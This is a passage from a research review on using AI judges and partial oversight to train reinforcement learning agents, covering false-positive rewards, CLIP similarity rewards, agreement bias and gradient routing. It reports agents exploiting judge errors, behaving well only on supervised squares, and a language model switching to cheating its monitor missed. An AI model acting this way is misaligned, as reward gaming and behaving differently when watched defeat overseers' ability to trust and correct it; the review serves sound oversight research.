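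*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) had already used a language model's morality scores to steer agents in text games. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) applied the idea to a 10 × 10 grid world, where GPT-3.5 scored written descriptions of events, such as "breaking a vase", from −10 to 10. The program supplied these descriptions, so GPT-3.5 couldn't mistake blood for a spill. An agent trained without the scores hit the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes, and an agent trained with them never did. The scores were close to those of 15 people for every event except eating in public, which respondents understood in different ways.

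Scores that are sensible individually can add up to favour an outcome the judge would reject. In another of Wang's grids, the agent had to break ten vases or kill one person to reach the exit. GPT-3.5 gave −3 for each broken vase and −10, the lowest possible score, for a killing. Breaking the vases therefore scored −30 in total and killing the person −10, so the reward favoured killing. When Wang asked GPT-3.5 to compare the two outcomes as a whole, it preferred the broken vases. Wang added a small bonus for the trajectories it preferred, and the agent eventually stopped killing the person.

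### Judging a move before its result

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, gave GPT-4o-mini a harder job. Their robot fetches milk across an 8 × 8 grid containing five crying babies and six sleeping ones. Entering a baby's square comforts a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one. GPT-4o-mini read a description of the situation and rated each possible move from the standpoint of five ethical traditions, including duty-based ethics and care ethics. The researchers combined the ratings into a reward. These are the averages in the journal version, *AMULED*:

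| Source of the reward | Steps to milk | Crying babies comforted | Sleeping babies woken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the milk only | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, five ethical traditions | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told only to be moral | 15.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Hand-written reward for both goals | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The feedback helped a great deal, but only when the prompt spelled out the ethical traditions. GPT-4o-mini's remaining errors came partly from poor spatial reasoning. It would sometimes identify a sleeping baby to the right, recognise that waking it was wrong, and still favour going right because the milk was that way, even though going up was just as quick. A judge that has to rate moves in advance needs some of the agent's navigational skill, and more of it than Whittingham's judge, which saw the result.

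AI feedback was more useful in a second game, where a driver has to rescue people without hitting other cars. A hand-written reward led to more rescues than AI feedback (19.1 against 13.6) but many more collisions (12.5 against 2.0), because it put so much weight on rescues. Dubey and colleagues did not check in either game whether people agreed with GPT-4o-mini's moral judgements. Their "human" feedback came from a program that followed ethical rules.

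### Norms that a judge would not already know

Two grid-world studies from 2026 use a program to report violations, so they show how well agents learn when enforcement is error-free. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash ended up behaving as safely with one warning bit per episode as with warnings that identified the dangerous step. One verdict per episode, as in Whittingham's experiment, can therefore be enough for an agent that can reason about what it did wrong.

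For an agent that learns only by trial and error, even perfect enforcement may not be enough. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, and penalised every violation. They trained a new reinforcement learning agent on each norm for a million steps. One type of agent always completed its tasks when violations and collisions went unpenalised, but its success rate was only 10.7% when they were penalised. Whittingham's robot may have avoided this drop because it could already find the fruit before it was penalised for killing the cat.

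Arbitrary norms would also be hard for an AI judge, as the altered Wordle rules were for Llama 3. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without a violation in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to work out a norm by watching others and being penalised, and in 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm. These results concern a model's own behaviour, but they suggest that a judge enforcing a local rule should have that rule in its prompt.

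## Vision-language rewards and the cost of false positives

A judge can make many mistakes and still train a good agent, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the agent does. Suppose the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per attempt, and each yes earns the agent a reward of 1. The judge accepts successful attempts with probability a and failed ones with probability b. A policy with success rate p then earns, on average,

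```
expected reward = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p
```

The expected reward rises with p whenever a is greater than b, so better policies earn more. If GPT-4's maze verdicts were right 77% of the time on successes and failures alike, a would be 0.77, b would be 0.23, and the expected reward would be 0.23 + 0.54p. A mouse that reaches the cheese in 10% of attempts would earn 0.28 on average, and one that reaches it in 90% would earn 0.72. A perfect judge would give them 0.1 and 0.9, so the errors shrink the gap by nearly half, but the better mouse still earns more.

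*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same result for language models. Learning advances if a − b is positive, stalls if it is zero and reverses if it is negative.

### Random errors cost time

Two judges with the same a − b, the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, can differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them. For example, a lenient judge that accepts every success and 77% of failures has the same a − b, 0.23, as a strict judge that accepts 23% of successes and no failures. If two policies succeed in 1% and 2% of attempts, their expected rewards differ by 0.0023 under either judge, but the lenient judge's verdicts vary far more from one attempt to the next. Telling the two policies apart therefore takes about 50 times as many attempts with the lenient judge.

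The comparison reverses when success is common. For policies that succeed in 98% and 99% of attempts, the strict judge needs about 50 times as many attempts as the other judge. Random false positives therefore do more harm than random false negatives early in training on a hard task, but less near the end.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) tested random reward errors on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. In some runs they relabelled failures as successes with a set probability, and in others they relabelled successes as failures. The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. Lin and colleagues argue that a false reward encourages the agent to return to the wrong place, whereas an agent that misses some rewards can learn from the others. But they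 drew each error separately, so no wrong place was rewarded reliably, and the extra noise may better explain the result of this test.

### How a failure can earn more than a success

The derivation assumes that the judge accepts all failures at the same rate. Suppose it accepts one kind of failure, stopping in the upper right corner, 90% of the time. A mouse that always stops there earns 0.90, while one that always reaches the cheese earns 0.77, so training favours stopping in the corner.

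Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal this. If corner stops made up 1% of the failures in the test, they would raise the average b only from 0.23 to 0.237. Training would then make them common. Studies of language models report the same weakness in averages. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that false rewards were concentrated on particular tasks, although the overall rate looked harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, warn that overall error rates don't describe the learning signal.

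Concentrated false negatives can be less harmful, because the agent may find a way around them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. If the judge rejects every success, however, the agent learns nothing.

The derivation also assumes one verdict per attempt. If the judge scores every step, even random false positives can add up to more reward than a success. With b at 0.23, a mouse that wanders for 50 steps collects 11.5 on average, while one that reaches the cheese in three moves, which ends the attempt, collects about 1.2.

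### Rewarding resemblance to an instruction

Vision-language rewards often do score every step. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied rewards based on how closely an agent's behaviour resembles a written instruction. They used three games:

- In a Minigrid task, the agent explores nine rooms and has to touch at least three objects in a given order.
- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft.
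- Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game of ladders, keys and locked doors in which rewards are very rare.

The researchers gave the agent a walkthrough for each game, such as 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scored the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the current instruction, and this score was added to the game's own reward. One version used only the latest frame, and the other a sequence of frames. Once the rewards for an instruction totalled 2.0, the system moved on to the next one, whether or not the agent had carried it out.

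CLIP learned mostly from ordinary images, so the researchers fine-tuned it on expert play. They had 80,000 examples for Minigrid and Crafter but only about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained only on the game's reward and with agents that also received an exploration bonus for seeing something new. The score combines success rates across all the subtasks, so an agent can't do well by mastering only a few.

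| Added reward | Minigrid | Crafter | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 16.8 | 0.151 |
| Exploration bonus | 55.5 | 19.7 | 0.174 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 12.4 | 9.4 | 0.142 |
| Similarity, sequence of frames | 19.4 | 10.8 | 0.150 |
| Similarity, latest frame, with bonus | 17.3 | 10.4 | 0.176 |
| Similarity, sequence of frames, with bonus | 30.9 | 11.8 | 0.178 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, the agents did worse with the similarity reward than with no added reward. The score of 19.4 is uncertain, with a spread of 10 points between runs, but the results with the exploration bonus are stronger evidence of harm. The bonus alone scored 55.5 in Minigrid, and adding the similarity reward cut this to 17.3 or 30.9. The similarity reward steered the agent away from what it would otherwise have learned, whereas an uninformative reward might only have slowed it a little.

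### Similar words and missing steps

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to two faults. The first is that similar descriptions can refer to very different outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so CLIP may treat them as nearly the same and reward an agent that takes the wrong pill.

The second fault is that the reward doesn't track whether the steps are complete or in the right order. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, picking up the tool may look similar enough to earn the reward. An agent that performs maintenance before turning off the machinery may also score well, because both actions are present.

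To test for these faults, the researchers altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched. They played the behaviour backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two tasks together, then swapped their order or removed one from either the behaviour or the instruction. The reward model still gave the altered pairs high scores, even though the researchers had used similar pairs as counterexamples in fine-tuning.

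Agents exploited these errors during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, they tended to collect reward for easy actions, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of attempting a well-timed jump. They even received rewards for falling off cliffs. Minigrid also produced many false negatives, probably because its plain coloured shapes look unlike the images CLIP was trained on, so false positives don't fully explain the low scores there.

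Huang and colleagues conclude that even an accurate reward model makes many false positives once an agent behaves differently from the experts. One reward model had a reported precision of 0.98 on held-out examples from Crafter, meaning that 98% of the behaviour it accepted matched the instruction. That figure is doubtful because, with the reported recall of 0.97, it would give an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.98, but the reported F1 score is 0.85. At the same recall, an F1 score of 0.85 implies a precision of about 0.76.

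Precision also falls when success is rare. A judge that accepts 97% of matching behaviour and 6% of everything else has a precision of about 0.75 if 16% of the behaviour matches. If only 1% matches, as may happen early in training, its precision is 0.14, so six out of seven rewards are false.

### False positives against false negatives

To compare the two kinds of error directly, Huang and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that had access to the agent's true position. In the false-negative version, the program withheld the reward for x% of the subgoals. In the false-positive version, it rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives reduced the agents' performance more than the false negatives did.

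However, the two types of error did not change the total reward by the same amount. On a map with 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each, at x = 20, the false-negative version removes 2 points of reward, while the false-positive version adds 200 small rewards totaling 20 points, twice as much as all the subgoals together. A fairer test would match the total reward added with the total removed.

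A second experiment in Montezuma's Revenge is more informative. The agent had to leave through a door, and simulated judges rewarded it for following the walkthrough. The learning score is the area under the reward curve, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner.

| Added reward | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Perfect judge | 0.29 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.55 | 100% |
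| Bonus and perfect judge | 0.61 | 100% |
| Bonus and judge that also rewards near misses | 0.18 | 73.3% |
| Bonus and judge that ignores order | 0.05 | 16.7% |

The judge that ignored the order of the instructions harmed training the most. It rewarded the agent for following the last instruction, "walk left to the door", before the agent had the key, so the agent kept going to the locked door. Completing every step would still have earned the most total reward, but the agent rarely got that far.

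Huang and colleagues treat the exploration bonus alone as the extreme case of false negatives, since a judge that never gives a reward is the same as no judge. Both faulty judges led to worse results than the bonus alone, which is good evidence that false positives can be worse than no reward from the judge at all. But this depends on the agent having the bonus. Without it, a judge that never gives a reward leaves the agent with plain training, and agents trained that way never reached the exit.

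On its own, the perfect judge trained the agent more slowly than the exploration bonus did. The walkthrough sent the agent down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, but agents with the bonus found that they could jump straight to a rope.

### The case for a pessimistic judge

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the asymmetry. They use a framework from *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021), in which the judge in effect supplies an estimate, h, of the reward an agent can expect from each state. The estimate is pessimistic if it never exceeds what the agent can confirm by looking one move ahead, which is the immediate reward for its best move plus the discounted h of the next state.

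If the estimate h is pessimistic, the bound on the policy's bias depends only on how far h falls short along the best route. If h is too high in some states, the bound gains a second term, which depends on the states the agent visits. Overestimates, unlike underestimates, draw the agent toward the states where they occur, so it visits those states more often and may find other overestimated states there.

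This feedback loop is a convincing reason to worry about false positives, but the theory doesn't show that false negatives are safe. In the mouse's maze, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first two squares on the short route are worth 9 and 10. Suppose h is correct for the first square, but the judge fails to recognise progress at the second and sets h to 0 there. From the first square, the best option now appears to be bumping into a wall and staying put, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the mouse has a reason to stop there. Since 8.1 is less than 9, the estimate is no longer pessimistic, even though the judge hasn't overestimated anything.

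A judge that scales down all its estimates by the same factor avoids this problem. By this argument, a consistently cautious judge is better than one that misses some successes and not others. A judge can also be too cautious, since one that estimates zero everywhere gives the agent no help.

### One reward, above a threshold

Huang and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. First, the agent gets a single reward of 1 for an instruction when the similarity score passes a threshold, and the system then moves on to the next instruction. They set the threshold using behaviour known to match its instruction, choosing a score that at least 90% of it should pass. Their printed pseudocode instead takes the 90th percentile of those scores, which would reject most correct behaviour, but the reported recall of 97% fits the description. The calibration uses no failures, so it controls the rate of false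 negatives but guarantees nothing about false positives.

The second part is a discount for instructions that trigger too often:

```
reward = 1 − f     if the score passes the threshold
reward = 0         otherwise
```

Here f is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which behaviour passed the threshold for that instruction. If "climb the ladder" passes on 30% of steps, it earns a reward of 0.7. Motif's median cut-off and message count served similar purposes in NetHack, although Motif counted repeats within a single game.

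| Added reward | Minigrid | Crafter | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy, latest frame | 37.5 | 8.0 | 0.162 |
| Remedy, sequence of frames | 33.6 | 9.4 | 0.156 |
| Remedy, latest frame, with bonus | 57.7 | 11.0 | 0.267 |
| Remedy, sequence of frames, with bonus | 56.2 | 13.1 | 0.279 |

Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 67% for the latest-frame version and 22% for the other, but these are improvements over the original similarity reward. The remedy looks weaker when compared with training that uses no judge. In Minigrid, it beat plain training, but even the better version with the exploration bonus scored 57.7, against 55.5 for the bonus alone, a difference about the size of the spread between runs. The remedy stopped the judge from hurting performance there, but the judge added almost nothing to the exploration bonus.

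Montezuma's Revenge is the exception. Agents trained with both the remedy and the bonus scored more than 50% higher than those trained with the bonus alone, and they picked up the key in the first room more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rarer rewards marked useful points along the way, while the bonus helped the agent explore between them. The scores were still very low, and no agent came close to finishing the game.

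In Crafter, every version stayed below the 16.8 that plain training reached. The discount made things worse because frequent rewards can be correct, as when a player repeatedly drinks water to survive. The walkthrough was also poor, since it gave a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond and no advice on what to do when a zombie attacks. Even a judge that recognised every completed step would have rewarded a bad strategy. The Crafter results are therefore weaker evidence about false positives than the results from the other two games.

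The remedy also barely reduces the reward for rare false positives. If a failing behaviour passes the threshold on 1% of steps, it still earns a reward of 0.99. The system then moves on, so the agent can no longer earn a reward for carrying out the instruction properly.

### Do judges that reason make the same mistakes?

CLIP compresses an instruction into one list of numbers, which helps explain why it overlooks a "not" or the order of two steps. A model that reasons in words can check each step separately. It may still accept too much, however. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had models from several companies judge about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. The models saw screenshots and actions, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of programs that checked the result. These are three of the models:

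| Judge | Successes accepted (a) | Failures accepted (b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 66% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 0.64 |

Every judge had a positive a − b, which would let an agent learn if the errors were random, but they were not. When the researchers sampled many verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash on failed web tasks, only 48% were correct, so a majority vote hardly helped. The judge caught 36% of failed web tasks when it could answer only "success" or "failure", and 47% when it could also answer "partial success".

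Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and put the first result in the basket, without sorting by price or checking out. Much like CLIP, the judge rewarded this incomplete task as a success, and it also generated reasons for the verdict. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn never to compare prices. The bias was worse when the judge was weaker or the agent stronger, which is the situation scalable oversight has to handle.

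The researchers reduced the bias by having the judge work in two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then assesses the attempt against that description. With this change, GPT-5 accepted 13% of failures instead of 22%, and nearly as many successes as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 24% of failures instead of 45%, but it also accepted fewer successes, 88% instead of 94%.

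This improvement also helped agents that received the judge's comments while they worked. A web agent succeeded on 45% of tasks without a judge, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. These agents read the feedback in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent has far more opportunity to find and repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

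### Ratings and confidence thresholds

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, used a reasoning judge's verdicts to train reinforcement learning agents. Gemini 1.5 Pro first described images of a simulated robot and then rated the robot's behaviour, for example as bad, average or good. A reward model learned to predict these ratings. The agents outperformed those trained on similarity scores or pairwise preferences in six of seven kinds of task, which ranged from opening a drawer to putting kitchen objects in their places. Each result is an average of three runs.

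The best number of rating categories was two for sweeping a puck into a hole, where success is clear-cut, and three for opening a drawer, which can be half done. Using four made results worse on both tasks, probably because Gemini applied the categories inconsistently. This fits the poor results for scores from 0 to 5 in NetHack.

Luu and colleagues' most useful change was to limit the influence of wrong labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the penalty grows without limit as the reward model's predicted probability for a label approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate. They instead used the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, which never exceeds 2 for a single example. Assuming a fixed rate of random errors, as Christiano and colleagues did with human raters, didn't help. A bounded loss makes the reward model less likely to learn isolated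 mistakes, but it helps little if Gemini consistently rates one kind of failure as good.

Luu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of Gemini's ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how many were false positives. In the kitchen tasks, every method also began with three human demonstrations per task. About 1,000 of the 1,500 ratings came from a warm-up phase before the agent began training, so the reward model had examples of success from the start. An agent without demonstrations would have given Gemini mostly failures to rate.

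A judge's yes-or-no verdict also omits its confidence. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to decide from short videos whether a robot had succeeded. Answering yes or no on 40 hand-labelled videos, it accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes. This gives a = 0.68 and b = 0.44, and more than a third of the accepted videos were failures. Counting an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 significantly reduced the number of false positives.

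Strict judging did little harm in this system. A learned simulator produced 500 imagined attempts for each kind of task, and the robot's policy learned by imitating the ones the judge accepted, so wrongly rejecting a success removed only one imagined attempt from the training data. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 87% of trials, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a robot without the threshold, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed to the gain.

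In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high threshold can remove the few rewards an agent gets at the start. Raising the threshold as the agent improves might avoid this, but random false positives do the most damage early in training, according to the noise calculation above. A threshold also works only if the judge is less confident about its false positives than about its correct verdicts. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias limited the gains from recalibrating a judge's confidence. A threshold could miss a mistake like GPT-4o-mini's description of a bloodstain as a spill if the model was as confident about it as about its correct verdicts.

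## Grid-world agents judged or advised only part of the time

Even cheap feedback becomes expensive over millions of steps, so an experimenter may want to help or check the agent only some of the time. Something then has to decide when. Four grid-world experiments make this decision in different ways:

| What decides | Environment | Source of the signal | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's uncertainty | A room with a key, a locked door and a goal | A small language model trained on correct moves | A probability for each move |
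| A limit on queries | Similar rooms, seen only in part | A general language model | Subgoals and short plans |
| Chance | A board with a diamond and a ghost | A program that is always right | A label for the square it reached |
| The agent and the overseer | A grid with lava | A simulated overseer | A random safe move |

An overseer needs more of the agent's own skill to advise on moves than to judge outcomes. The overseer of the lava grid only has to recognise danger, and the program on the diamond board only has to report where the agent ended up. In the experiments with keys and doors, the model advises on moves, so the results can't show whether a model can supervise a task it can't do.

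### Weighting advice by uncertainty

*Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) used BERT, a small, early language model, to advise an agent in MiniGrid. The agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained BERT on 21,500 states that a program had labelled with the correct move, and it then chose correctly 90% of the time.

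During the agent's training, BERT reads a description of the board at every step and gives each move a probability. To estimate its uncertainty, the researchers run it several times on the same description, switching off a random 10% of its neurons each time. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. They average the resulting probabilities and calculate the entropy of the average, H, which is 0 when one move has all the probability and 1 when all moves are equally likely. The agent draws its move from a mixture:

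```
P(move) = (1 − H) × P_adviser(move) + H × P_agent(move)
```

Suppose a mouse can go only right or up, and three runs of the adviser give "right" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99. The average is 0.98 and H is 0.14, so the adviser contributes 86% of the mixture. If the runs give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, H is 0.97 and the mouse follows its own policy almost entirely. Because the method reduces the weight only of uncertain advice, an adviser that gives 0.98 to the wrong direction every time also has an H of 0.14 and still contributes 86% of the mixture.

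The researchers trained each agent for 3,040 episodes and measured the area under its reward curve:

| Guidance | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| None | 938 |
| Adviser's weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 | 2,978 |
| Adviser without dropout | 4,240 |
| Adviser with dropout, weighted by uncertainty | 4,319 |

The advice clearly helped, but dropout added less than 2%, and every result comes from the same random seed. The large gain over the agent with the falling weight is also weak evidence for using uncertainty, because that agent received less and less advice regardless of how good the advice was. A constant weight would have been a better comparison.

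BERT's uncertainty exceeded 50% for 80% of its wrong advice, compared with 76% without dropout. These figures don't include how often it exceeded 50% for correct advice, so an adviser that was always uncertain would score 100%. The Brier score covers both correct and wrong advice by averaging the squared difference between the adviser's confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. BERT scored 0.20. An adviser that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would score 0.09. BERT's confidence was therefore less informative than a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, unless that accuracy was about 72% or lower on the states the agent visited.

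BERT was slightly more accurate in a smaller version of the game (93%), but the agent it advised earned less reward. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute this partly to greater overconfidence on the easier board.

Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained BERT on routes from A*, an algorithm that finds shortest paths. BERT then agreed with A* on 99.17% of moves. These are the agents' success rates over 1,000 training episodes:

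| Guidance | 4 × 4 board | 8 × 8 board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Adviser's weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Adviser without dropout | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Adviser with dropout, weighted by uncertainty | 99.9% | 99.7% |

These percentages include the earliest episodes. On the small board, the agent with uncertainty-weighted advice failed only once in 1,000 attempts, although its policy did not change until after the fiftieth. It can't have learned the game by then, so the result mainly shows that the adviser could play it. Bhatta and colleagues report no test of the trained agent without its adviser. They also used a single seed and, for each board size, always put the key, door and goal in the same places. The 0.1% is hard to explain, since that agent started under the adviser's full control.

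BERT's confidence differed from its accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 15 in the earlier study. If it was right 99% of the time, nearly all of this difference must be underconfidence. That is safer than overconfidence, but it gives more weight to an untrained agent. BERT's uncertainty also reportedly separated right from wrong advice perfectly, but such an accurate adviser gives little wrong advice on which to test this.

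Neither study reduced the number of queries. Bhatta and colleagues ran BERT eight times for every move, or about 58,000 times over the 7,286 steps on the small board. The agent received advice on every move, and the uncertainty changed only how much that advice counted. An experimenter could use the same measure to decide when to consult a more expensive model, but neither study tried this.

### Thirty queries and a memory

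*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) limits the number of queries by storing answers for reuse. Before training, OpenAI's o4-mini suggests subgoals, such as going to the key and then picking it up, and short sequences of moves. These are stored in a memory, and the agent's own best attempts are added later. During training, the system requests more advice only when the agent's behavior hasn't matched anything in the memory for several episodes in a row. It discards answers that seem unreliable, for example by sampling three and requiring at least two to agree.

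The system compares each of the agent's moves with the memory and gives it a utility:

```
utility = confidence × estimated progress × subgoal match × similarity
```

Similarity is 1 if the agent's position, direction and action all match a stored move, and 0.7 if only the direction differs. With a confidence of 0.8, estimated progress of 0.9 and a full subgoal match, a move that differs only in direction gets a utility of about 0.5. The training algorithm adds a fraction of this utility to its estimate of how much better the move was than the agent's average. The fraction shrinks towards zero during training, so the agent eventually learns from the true reward alone.

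The researchers compared MIRA with LLM4Teach, an earlier method that queries a language model about every step in a training batch. On DoorKey, another key-and-door game, MIRA's agent succeeded in 95.3% of tests with new layouts and LLM4Teach's in 97.0%. An agent trained only on the true reward succeeded in 2.3%, and one with ready-made skills in 89.7%. On a version with distracting objects, MIRA used about 30 queries per run, while LLM4Teach used more than 500. The difference in success between MIRA and LLM4Teach on DoorKey was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in MIRA's favour to 12 points in LLM4Teach's, so the results don't rule out a moderate loss from using fewer queries.

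Nourzad and Joe-Wong also varied the number of queries during training on DoorKey:

| Guidance | Final return |
|---|---|
| No language model | 0.009 |
| Stored advice from before training | 0.295 |
| Stored advice and 10 queries during training | 0.902 |
| Stored advice and 20 queries during training | 0.910 |

The first ten queries tripled the return, while the next ten sped up learning but hardly changed the final result. Part of the benefit may come from asking when the agent was stuck, but the study included no comparison with asking at random times, so the value of the timing is unknown.

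This trigger can also miss mistakes. If the memory contains a bad plan and the agent follows it, the agent's moves match the memory, so the system doesn't request help. The progress estimate offers some protection, but in these games a program calculates it from the shortest path to the subgoal. So some of the guidance came from knowledge of the map, which the agent trained only on the true reward did not have.

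To test the effect of bad advice, Nourzad and Joe-Wong replaced o4-mini with Gemini Pro late in training and stopped filtering the answers. Learning slowed and the final return fell slightly. This test gives little evidence about bad advice at the start, when the memory has the most influence. In another test, they used Gemma 3 as the adviser from the beginning, and the agent did poorly because Gemma recommended checking the door after every pickup.

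### The diamond and the ghost

If the labels are always correct but cover only some episodes, any failure must come from how much of the agent's behaviour they cover, or which parts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues built such a test in *Gradient Routing* (2024). A program places an agent, a diamond and a ghost at random on a 5 × 5 board. The agent is supposed to reach the diamond, and the episode ends when it reaches either object or after 32 steps.

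Each of the two objects' squares is independently under oversight with probability p, and the agent can see which squares are. If the agent reaches an object's square that is under oversight, the training system learns which object was there. If the square is not under oversight, the system learns only that the agent reached one of the two objects.

In ordinary training, the agent gets −1 for reaching a ghost on a supervised square and +1 for reaching a diamond or an unsupervised ghost, with a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose the ghost is two steps away and the diamond is five. Reaching the diamond is worth 0.97⁵, or 0.86. Reaching the ghost is worth −0.94 if its square is supervised and 0.94 if it isn't. The agent therefore earns the most by avoiding supervised ghosts and going to unsupervised ones whenever they are closer than the diamond. The trained agents learned approximately this policy.

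The agent learned to avoid the ghost on supervised squares but not elsewhere, because avoiding it elsewhere earned no extra reward. The visible flags let the agent learn a separate policy for each case, and both policies earned full reward. An experimenter who examined only supervised squares would see only the ghost-avoiding behaviour.

If the agent couldn't see the flags, the same rate of supervision, p = 10%, would in principle be enough to make it choose diamonds. A ghost would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, before discounting, and a diamond 1. Since 0.97⁷ is 0.81, the diamond would be the better choice even if it were seven steps farther away, the largest possible difference on this board. At p = 1%, however, a ghost would be worth 0.98, and the agent would choose it whenever it was nearer. The penalty would have to rise from 1 to about 19 to prevent this.

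Ignoring the unlabelled arrivals is unreliable. When Cloud and colleagues tried this, the agent failed to learn the best policy when p was below 40%. The agent's choices determined which episodes remained in the training data, so those episodes were not a random sample. In another test, they labelled a random share of all episodes, wherever the agent went, and the agent eventually learned to go to the diamond almost optimally. Whether the agent's behaviour affects which episodes get labelled therefore matters more than the number of labels.

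Gradient routing instead uses the labels to determine which part of the agent's network to update. The network has two parts, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching either object. When a label identifies which object the agent reached, training updates only the corresponding part. On other episodes, it updates the network as usual. After training, the researchers switch off the ghost part. At 5% oversight, the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained by the other practical methods with six times as much oversight.

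At 10% oversight, the agent trained on randomly labelled episodes needed three to four times as many training steps to match the agent trained with gradient routing, but ended with a return about 0.2 higher. The routed agent rarely sought out a ghost, but it would walk into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The comparison also omits early stopping, an easy change that would probably have strengthened the ordinary-training baseline, whose true return was low late in training. Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic and narrow.

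Oversight can also miss a type of behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles with a monitor that detected only one way of cheating. When they penalised the detected method, the model switched to an undetected one in about 26% of attempts, whereas gradient routing reduced all cheating to nearly zero.

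### An agent that can ask for oversight

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, let the agent and its overseer decide when to use oversight. They trained an agent to cross a 10 × 12 grid along dirt paths. They then froze its policy and added lava at three places on those paths, so the agent walked through all three.

Next they trained two further policies on top of the fixed one. At each step, one policy chooses whether the agent plays its planned move or asks for help, and the other simultaneously chooses whether the overseer trusts the agent or checks the move. A correction replaces the planned move only when the agent asks and the overseer checks. The correction is a random move that avoids lava, because the simulated overseer can detect danger but not the route to the goal.

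Both policies receive the same reward: −50 for entering lava, −0.1 for asking, −0.1 for checking and −0.05 for every step. A correction carries a penalty of 0.2, so it improves the expected reward if the planned move has more than a 0.4% chance of entering lava (0.2 / 50), ignoring the penalty for any detour. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The rates of asking and checking fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%, and the agent still reached the goal. Correcting every move would also have avoided the lava, but it would have replaced the skilled agent's moves with random ones.

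The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the human is no worse off when the agent benefits from playing instead of asking. They acknowledge that this is true by definition in this experiment, because both sides have the same reward. They also prove a weaker guarantee for rewards that differ slightly. In a test where asking and checking carried different penalties for the two sides, the agent still learned to avoid all the lava.

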